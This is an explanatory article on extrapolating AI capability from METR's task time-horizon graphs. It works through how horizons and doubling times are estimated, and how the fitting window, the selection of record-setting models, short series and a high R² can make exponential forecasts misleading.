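# Extrapolating AI capability from doubling-time graphs: how exponential fits mislead and how to check them

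## How a doubling-time graph is made

To extrapolate from a doubling-time graph, a forecaster plots a quantity against time, sees that it has doubled at roughly regular intervals, and assumes that it will keep doubling at the same pace. The method is older than modern AI. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that engineers were fitting about twice as many components into the same area of a chip each year, and he expected this to continue. "Moore's Law" held up for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express.

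The best-known doubling-time graph for AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It shows the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the same tasks. METR published the graph in March 2025 and has added new models since. AI researchers and investors study it for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and many AI forecasts start from its slope.

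### Doublings and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed rate of compound interest grow this way. Growth by a fixed amount, say ten minutes every month, is linear. The doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles, is a convenient way to state how fast it grows. If a quantity starts at y₀ and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it has reached

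y = y₀ × 2^(t/T).

Such growth is hard to read on an ordinary axis. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some of METR's points in round numbers: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a chart one metre tall, with 12 hours at the top, GPT-5 would be at 25 centimetres, o1 below 6 centimetres, GPT-4 at about 6 millimetres and GPT-3.5 less than a millimetre from the bottom.

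A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios. The step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the count of doublings that lead to it from 1, so log₂ 8 = 3, and fractions of a doubling are allowed. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula above gives

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T,

which is a straight line in t with slope 1/T. Exponential growth therefore looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The slope counts doublings per day (or per month), and the doubling time is its inverse.

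Two measurements are enough to calculate a doubling time. METR puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, an increase of log₂(320/3.5), or about 6.51, doublings. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later. Dividing 986 by 6.51 gives about 151 days per doubling, or a little more than fivefold growth per year.

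The same line can be extended to month-long tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times 320 minutes, which is almost exactly five more doublings. At 151 days per doubling, the line reaches month-long tasks in December 2027. This calculation is easy, which is a large part of the graph's appeal and also a reason for care. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the example provides no evidence that growth between them was exponential or that it will stay exponential. METR uses more points and a more careful two-step procedure.

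### From test results to a time horizon

The first step is to produce a single number for each AI model that can be compared across years. Standard benchmarks do this badly because each covers a limited range of difficulty. Models soon score near the top, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the problem with a chart of several benchmarks. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading-comprehension scores would rise rapidly after 2016.

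*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the graph, puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a person. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the model is estimated to succeed half of the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it is estimated to succeed 80% of the time. METR used length, according to its shorter 2025 announcement with the same title, because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but to fail at stringing many steps together.

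The tasks come from three collections, 170 in all, which together make up the task suite, the fixed set on which METR measures every model:

- HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from about one minute to around 30 hours long. At the short end a model looks up a fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules left for the model to infer from examples.
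- RE-Bench supplies 7 open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each of which METR counts as eight hours.
- SWAA supplies 66 single-step items of 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to hold a password.

METR wrote the SWAA items because older models would otherwise have had no measurable horizon. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on every task in HCAST and RE-Bench. The early part of the graph, from 2019 to 2022, is therefore based on quick multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items, while the later part is based mostly on tasks in which a model writes and runs code.

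To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, who worked in the same environment as the AI agents. It paid them bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, later wrote on METR's site that the ordinary mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. The mean leaves out failed attempts, and people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished, so Kwa and colleagues expect their lengths for the hardest tasks to be too short, if anything. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, nobody had completed a timed attempt under the proper conditions, so METR's researchers estimated the length.

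The models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. A scaffold, a program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results, lets them run code and edit files. A scoring program grades each attempt. When a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold at human performance and counts everything below it as failure. This rule matters most on the long tasks. On RE-Bench, for example, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so even good partial progress counts as failure. When Kwa and colleagues gave credit for partial scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept the stricter rule because, on most tasks, reaching an average score of one half is easier than matching a person half the time.

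What remains is to turn a table of successes and failures into a horizon. For each model separately, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the human time for that task, and h and β are the fitted parameters. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses logistic regression, which finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because HCAST contains groups of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, METR gives each task in a group of n a weight of 1/√n to keep large groups from dominating the result.

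The first version of the paper, for example, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, these figures imply a β very close to 1, and at β = 1 the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The curve then gives the model about a two-in-three chance of success on a half-hour task, one in three on a two-hour task and one in five on a four-hour task. Success declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths, with no sudden drop at 59 minutes.

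The formula also ties the two horizons together, because h and β determine the 80% horizon. Kwa therefore warns against treating the 80% horizon as an independent measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve can flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon.

The time a task takes humans is a good but imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Across all models, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. The remaining variation shows up as differences between tasks of similar length. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current values, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Half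 of the time" therefore describes the suite as a whole, and the chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be far from 50%.

The horizon on the vertical axis is measured in hours of human work. It is not the time for which a model can work on its own, which is the misreading METR's staff correct most often. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

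### From time horizons to a doubling time

The second step puts each model on a graph, with the date on which its developer announced it along the bottom and the logarithm of its horizon up the side, and draws the best straight line:

log h = a + b × (release date).

The best-fitting line here is the ordinary least squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Each distance is called a residual and can be measured in doublings on this axis. A model one doubling above the line has twice the horizon that the line gives for its date. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is 1/b, where b is the slope of the line.

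Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much chance in the selection of tasks could change the result. They drew a new suite at random from their own groups of tasks, with some groups appearing twice and others not at all, drew again among the tasks in each group and among the attempts at each task, and repeated the whole calculation. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval, the range of values that the data do not rule out at that level. Horizons for single models were uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. The slope was less uncertain, because a draw with many easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together and shifts the line upward without tilting it much.

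The paper's main result was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first version gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249. The current version, which includes OpenAI's o3, gives 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. In the first version, the doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 213 days, although the 80% horizons themselves were roughly five times shorter. The line is fitted to 12 frontier models, meaning models that set a new record on the measure when they came out. R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, was at least 0.96 under every reported variant of the method. The line is a strong description of six years of past data, from GPT-2, whose horizon was a matter of seconds, to models that managed tasks of an hour or more, but it rests on only those 12 points.

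Kwa and colleagues extended the line to forecast that AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They wrote that if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. They call the extrapolation naive and list reasons why growth might speed up or slow down, including limits on computing power and the use of AI in AI research.

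A calculation in the paper's appendix shows that such a forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the measured horizons. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month is about eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling used in the example. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, the forecast slips by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long as estimated would delay it by 4.8 years. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move the date by less than two years. This is why Kwa regards the slope, which sets the doubling time, as the paper's most important number, and why he thinks it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A forecaster who has the slope wrong therefore gets little help from accurate measurements of today's models.

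METR has since revised the original suite, TH1.0. In January 2026 it released TH1.1 (METR, 2026), which has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Only 5 of those 31 have lengths that METR measured by timing people; the other lengths are estimates. METR reran 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. The table gives the TH1.1 values for five models from 2025, as METR published them in January 2026, before it corrected an error in its fitting procedure that March.

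| AI model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.3 |

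*TH1.1 values from before METR's correction of March 2026.*

The line is fitted to the values in the last column. They rise by 2.4 doublings in nine months, with one drop. Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 and scored lower, so by the usual definition it was not a frontier model. The intervals are wide on this scale. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covers about two doublings, or about ten months of progress at 151 days per doubling.

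The doubling time also depends on the task suite. For the same two models that gave 151 days above, METR's earlier estimates on TH1.0 were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Those values are 5.7 doublings apart, which over the same 986 days gives a doubling time of 172 days. METR judged that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The choice of starting year changes the result more, from 196 days for the whole series to 89 days for models since 2024. The suite changed again in November 2026 with TH2, the subject of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of TH2's new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable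 Tasks* (2026).

Anyone who extrapolates such a line has therefore decided which models and dates to include, which curve to fit, how much to trust a handful of points, and whether the slope has changed. They have also decided whether the suite still has tasks hard enough for the newest models, what a doubling of task length means, and whether progress on these tasks represents progress in general. The graph may not show any of these decisions.

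## Choosing the start date and the models

The same measurements can support very different forecasts, depending on the start date of the fit. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023, in addition to the doubling times for the whole series since 2019 and for models since 2024.

The choice of fitting window moves the projected date of a one-month horizon by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, and a one-month horizon is 4.97 doublings above that. Those doublings would take 976, 650 or 440 days from the release date, depending on the window.

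| First year of the fitting window | Doubling time on TH1.0 (days) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (days) | Growth per year at the TH1.1 pace | One-month horizon at the TH1.1 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | late July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold | February 2027 |

*All values are from before METR's correction of March 2026.*

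The earliest and latest dates are almost 18 months apart. The gap widens for more distant targets, to about two and a half years for a horizon of twelve working months.

Changing the task suite also affects the short windows more. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed between TH1.0 and TH1.1, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but the doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the new suite. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, lowering the left end of the line, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, raising the right end.

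METR's original forecast also depended on the period used for the fit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend, they put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was fitted to only seven frontier models.

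In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that depended on the same choice. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would have by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes on TH1.0 and applying the table's doubling times for that suite, the three windows give about 20, 26 and 62 hours. Her forecast was therefore close to the results from the longer windows.

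In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative. By then METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from 320 minutes over those two and a half months with the three TH1.1 doubling times gives roughly 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. The result does not show which window was right, because all three values are well inside the interval.

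### The case for a recent window

The trend on METR's graph steepens around 2024, plausibly because of how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that using this kind of training for long sequences of actions could explain the faster growth. If so, growth in the years before such training is a poor basis for predicting the pace that followed.

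The early points are also the weakest measurements on the graph. GPT-2 got 40% of the SWAA items right, and on some of them a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The model used in place of GPT-3.5 got 95% of the SWAA items right but only 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon falls between the two collections, where the suite has few tasks. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later versions that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the later versions are better, their points are too high and the long line is too flat.

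*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, makes a prominent case for using the recent window. The author puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, between four months for 2024–2025 and three months for 2025 alone. That gives growth of "10x per year", compared with about 3.3x for a doubling time of seven months. This estimate is moderate, since tenfold growth corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, close to METR's old figure for models since 2024, while the new figure of 88.6 days means 17-fold growth. To check that the speedup is not peculiar to METR's coding tasks, the author cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

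Even so, the author's best guess is that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets, but once it uses a large part, it can grow little faster than the budgets themselves. The author thinks at least one of three things must happen: progress slows, the benchmarks max out without general AI arriving, or general AI arrives in the late 2020s.

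The expected slowdown changes the forecast a lot. Two years at the fast pace would make horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, and growth would then return to the old rate. If the doubling time went from 3.5 back to 7 months at the end of 2026, the one-month horizon would arrive around September 2027, the same month as on the trend line since 2023. A forecaster can therefore accept that the recent window describes 2024 and 2025 and still reject the date obtained by extending it.

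The bend is also less clear at a higher success rate. A commenter on the essay noted that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, then rose rapidly, and returned to its earlier slope after o3, in April 2025. The faster growth looks temporary on that graph.

### The case for a long window

In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, the horizon doubled about every six months, but models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, and extended the series back to 2019 with the SWAA items.

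The added points fit the later ones reasonably well. Without the SWAA items, models since 2023 gave a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for all tasks and years, and the difference was within the margin of error. Errors in the crude early measurements also have a limited effect on the trend, because those measurements are so far from the newest ones. GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds is about 13 doublings below that of Claude Opus 4.5, so an error of a factor of two in it would change the rise by one doubling out of 13, or 8%. The same error in GPT-4's horizon would change the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 by 15%.

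Kwa and colleagues also warn that the gains from reinforcement learning could be a one-time boost, with developers making the easy improvements first. A trend fitted over a long window averages over such boosts, which is reasonable if more of them will come at a similar rate. But if the new methods have permanently raised the pace, the fit will underestimate future progress.

Whatever caused the bend, the long window also gives a forecaster less freedom to choose a start date that suits the conclusion.

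### Why a date picked from the graph biases the slope

Suppose that the horizon has doubled steadily every 200 days, and that measurement errors scatter the points around the line. Somewhere, a few low points will happen to precede a few high ones, and the graph will seem to bend there. A forecaster who starts the fit at the apparent bend has selected a low first point. If the fit covers seven models released 100 days apart, and the first point is half a doubling too low and the last half a doubling too high, the fitted doubling time falls from 200 days to 165.

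Errors of this size are harmful mainly because the forecaster's choice of start date pushes them in one direction. Trying many start dates and keeping the steepest line also biases the slope upward, because even if each slope is right on average, the largest of several noisy estimates is on average too large.

A forecaster who expects a plateau can make the opposite mistake by starting the fit at a high point. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to a different benchmark and gives a doubling time of 4.8 months for models from June 2023 to February 2026. A least-squares line through the published values from June 2024 on gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Starting one model later, at o1-preview in September 2024, lengthens this to 6.2 months because o1-preview was far above the trend. On METR's suite, by contrast, a later start makes progress look faster.

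The end date matters too. On TH1.0, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. These two points give a doubling time of 247 days, slower than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes, and measuring from o3 to that model gives a doubling time of 137 days. METR didn't publish that result until 19 December, so for a month its graph seemed to suggest that progress was slowing.

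The best protection is to fix the start date before the new data arrive, so that errors in those data cannot influence the choice. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, so later models provide a fairer test of the faster pace. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in that report, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days on average. This pace, a rough estimate from two endpoints, is much faster than one doubling every seven months, but slower than the 88.6 days from a window that includes the points that first suggested the speed-up.

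A forecaster can also use an outside event to choose the start date. METR's TH1.1 data begin in 2023 because older models were no longer available or would have needed large changes to the scaffold. A forecaster who believes that reasoning models changed the trend could start with o1-preview. But AI has had so many notable releases that one can be found near almost any date, so using an event protects against bias only if, before the graph showed a change, there was already a reason to expect that event to cause one. Formal tests for a change in slope can correct for having searched over many dates.

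If neither kind of date is available, a forecaster can report the results for every reasonable window, as METR did in January. A reader who sees only "February 2027" cannot know that a different starting year moves the date to July 2028.

### How the choice of models changes the line

METR fits its line only to models that set a record. This is sensible because most forecasts concern the best available AI, but it also favours models whose measured results were high by chance.

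Suppose three models have the same true horizon, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the three errors is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above zero. The record-holder's measured horizon is therefore about 0.42 doublings too high on average, or about a third longer than its true horizon.

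If this bias is the same size, c, throughout the series, the line becomes

log₂ h = a + c + b × (release date).

The constant c raises the whole line without changing the slope b, so the doubling time is still correct. But the line reaches any given horizon too early, by c times the doubling time. At 196.5 days per doubling, 0.42 doublings is 83 days.

The slope changes when the bias grows over time, which can happen when noise grows. Suppose three equally capable models compete for each record, and the error grows from half a doubling to one doubling over a two-year window. The bias then rises by 0.42 doublings, and a true doubling time of 196.5 days appears as 176 days. If the number of competitors also rises from three to six, it appears as about 160 days.

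Both conditions are realistic. METR's confidence interval on TH1.1 spans about 2.1 doublings for GPT-4 and 3.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra attributes the extra noise to a shortage of very long tasks and to guesswork about how long humans take to complete them. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The number of competitors has also grown. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no competitors on METR's graph, but in 2025 several companies released models within weeks of one another.

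Half a doubling is probably an overestimate of the independent part of the noise. The models largely share the error that Kwa and colleagues traced to the selection of tasks, and a shared error doesn't change which model scores higher. METR also ran five models on the old tasks on each of two testing platforms. Each model's two results differed by 0.1 to 0.6 doublings, which suggests an error of about a quarter of a doubling per measurement, some of it due to the platforms themselves. This estimate leaves out the error that arises when a model happens to be good at the particular tasks in the suite. Even so, errors of this size can determine which models count as record-holders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on one platform and 164 on the other, and the record at its release was GPT-5's 138.

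Selecting only record-setting models hardly changed the slope for 2025 in METR's TH1.0 data. A least-squares line through all ten 2025 models in METR's comparison table gives a doubling time of 150 days, and a line through the seven that set a record at their release gives 147 days.

Dropping some of the record-holders changed the doubling time more. By January 2026, METR had rerun only four of the seven on TH1.1, leaving out Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had raised the record modestly. A line fitted to the old values for the remaining four doubles every 124 days. Part of the faster growth on TH1.1 may therefore come from the shorter list of models, and METR notes that the two trends since 2023 use overlapping but not identical sets.

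METR's choice of which models to measure is another source of selection. *How to game the METR plot* contains the objection that METR adds a model only when it expects the model to push the frontier. METR describes a looser practice, in which it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI and sometimes tests models out of curiosity. It also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, for example, it had no time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

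Leaving out weak models doesn't change a line fitted only to record-holders. It does affect a fit to every model on METR's page, so forecasters who use them all to avoid selection are still relying partly on METR's choices. Leaving out a record-holder matters more, especially near the end of a short window. Some of the strongest models are not public. Recent progress looks faster when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

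## How little a short series can say

A recent fitting window often contains only a few models. The TH1.1 table has five models from 2025, few enough to do the whole calculation by hand. They cover the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate the March 2026 correction.

### A regression on five points

| AI model | Days since the first release (x) | Horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm (y) | Value on the fitted line | Residual (doublings) |
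|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.91 | 6.13 | −0.23 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 | 6.57 | +0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 101 | 6.66 | 6.87 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 | 7.53 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 | 8.45 | −0.13 |

*Residuals calculated before rounding.*

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns, here day 115 and 7.11. The upper sum is 385.7 and the lower one 45,470, so b is 0.00848 doublings per day. Its inverse, the doubling time, is 118 days.

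The squared residuals sum to 0.284. Dividing by n − 2 (3 for five points) and taking the square root gives a scatter s of 0.31 doublings, so a typical model's horizon is off the line by about a quarter. The divisor is n − 2 because the line's height and slope were fitted to the same points. R² is 0.92.

On a graph, this would look like a convincing trend. The uncertainty in the slope is nevertheless large. Its standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, is

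SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.308 / 213.2 = 0.00144 doublings per day.

A 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors to each side of the estimated slope b. With many points t is close to 1.96, but with five it is 3.18, because fitting a line to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. The five points are compatible with a true scatter anywhere from 0.17 to 1.15 doublings. The interval for the slope therefore runs from 0.0039 to 0.0131 doublings per day, which means a doubling time between 76 and 257 days. The doubling-time interval is lopsided because the doubling time is the inverse of the slope.

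Both of METR's competing doubling times, 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, are inside this interval, so we can't choose between them from the five points alone. An extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5 reaches a horizon of 167 hours in July 2027 at the central estimate, but across the interval the date ranges from December 2026 to May 2029.

Removing a single model makes the estimate much less certain. Claude Opus 4 set no record, so a forecaster who fits only frontier models would leave it out. Without it, the doubling time hardly changes, at 120 days, but the interval widens to between 66 and about 690 days, mainly because t rises to 4.30 with only two spare points. The 167-hour date could then fall anywhere from October 2026 to spring 2035.

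### Why the span of dates matters so much

The formula for SE(b) divides the scatter by the spread of the dates, so halving the scatter reduces the error as much as doubling the span. But a forecaster can lengthen the span many times over by adding older models, while measurement noise limits how small the scatter can get.

If the same five points, with the same residuals and slope, were spread over six years instead of nine months, the standard error would be eight times smaller and the interval for the doubling time would shrink to between 110 and 126 days. To get that interval from nine months of data, the scatter would have to fall to 0.04 doublings, with models typically within 3% of the line. A test that measures horizons to within a factor of two can't be relied on to produce such a close fit. Adding more models within the same nine months would help more slowly, because halving the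 standard error takes about four times as many.

If an error raises the last point on the graph by half a doubling, the fitted line becomes steeper. The slope changes much more if the series covers nine months than if it covers six years.

### Why error grows with distance

Forecasting a particular future model adds further uncertainty. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 9* (2015), from a statistics course, derives the standard error of a prediction. In the notation used here, for a new point at date x₀ it is

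SE(x₀) = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²).

The 1 under the root stands for the new model's scatter around the line, which would remain even if we knew the line exactly. The 1/n stands for the error in the line's height at the centre of the data. The last term comes from the error in the slope. It is zero at the centre and grows with the square of the distance from it, because a line that is slightly too steep is further off with every month away from the centre.

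For a model released on 24 November 2026, a year after the last point, the three terms are 1, 0.2 and 6.0. The third, which comes from uncertainty about the slope, is more than four fifths of the total. The line gives a horizon of 50 hours, with a 95% prediction interval of 8 to 309 hours, or one working day to almost two working months. For a model released a year after that, the line gives 426 hours, with an interval of 23 to about 7,900 hours.

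These limits come from converting logarithms back to hours, which is valid for a prediction interval. The 50-hour figure, however, is the median of the predicted horizons. Their mean would be higher, because errors above the line are larger in hours than errors below it.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential partly because R² was at least 0.96 on the series since 2019. They had only 12 frontier models, and a curve with two parameters already fit well, so they thought more flexible curves would probably overfit by following the noise. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the curve simple, but much weaker evidence that the growth is exponential.

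For a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation between the two variables, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10* explains. Any series that keeps rising is correlated with time. If five values at evenly spaced dates rise at least once and never fall, the R² of a straight-line fit is at least 0.5. If the only change is a single jump between the second and third dates, R² is 0.75.

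R² does little to show whether the 2025 horizons grew linearly or exponentially. A straight line through the horizons in minutes, rising about 29 minutes a month, has an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the exponential. These values are on different scales, but when the errors of both fits are measured in doublings, each has an R² of 0.92. Yet the linear fit reaches a one-month horizon in 2053, while the exponential reaches it in 2027. The longer series rules out linear growth, because Kwa and colleagues found that a linear fit to it was poor.

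In an example with more data, University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless* generates 50 points from a squared relationship with some random noise. The curve is plain on a graph, but a straight line through the points still has an R² of about 0.85. Harvard University's *Fun with R2* quotes a 1991 textbook by the econometrician Arthur Goldberger: "a high R2 is not evidence in favor of the model".

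R² compares the residuals with the total variation, so it also rises with the length of the series. The horizon rose by nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. If 12 models were spread evenly over that range, a fit with an R² of 0.96 would still typically miss by about 0.7 doublings. That is more than twice the scatter of the five-point fit, even though the five-point fit has a lower R². Dropping Claude Opus 4 from the five-point fit raises its R² slightly, to 0.93, but makes the interval for the doubling time far wider.

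The residuals are more informative than R². If growth were slowing, the points at both ends would tend to be below the line and those in the middle above it. In the five-point fit, both ends are below the line, but with so few points this can easily happen by chance. The usual regression tests do not show whether growth is slowing either, because they assume a straight-line relationship, as the Carnegie Mellon lecture warns, and test only whether the line is flat.

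### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 76 to 257 days is wide, but it should be wider, because the calculation used only METR's central estimate for each model and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the last point in the series, runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and that point affects the slope more than any other. With the other four points unchanged, raising its horizon from 170 to 729 minutes would shorten the doubling time from 188 to 79 days.

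If errors of this kind are independent from model to model, they show up as scatter and the formula allows for them. But METR's intervals for the five models correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.45 doublings, while the points scatter by only 0.31. With five points, this difference may be luck, but we would also expect it if the models share much of their error.

There is good evidence that the errors in different models' scores are correlated, since all the models are tested on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length predicted. The average correlation between models was 0.38, so a task that was unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be hard for others too. A shared error that stays constant doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that changes over time alters the slope of the fitted line.

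METR found an error of this kind in its own calculations, involving regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a curve is fitted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Suppose that, over a short series, the correction grew evenly with release date, from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time would rise from 118 to 137 days. The residuals and the standard error of the slope would not change, so nothing in the original regression could have revealed the mistake.

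The human times for the tasks are another shared source of error. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 results, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its author warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as known. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

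All these intervals also depend on the curve being right. In the reanalysis, four curves fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If growth is not exponential, there is no single doubling time to estimate.

### One model's horizon and the long-run slope

Other slopes on METR's graph may be less uncertain than the one for 2025. The uncertainty about a single model's horizon and the uncertainty about the trend have different causes, though critics of the graph sometimes assume that the first determines the second.

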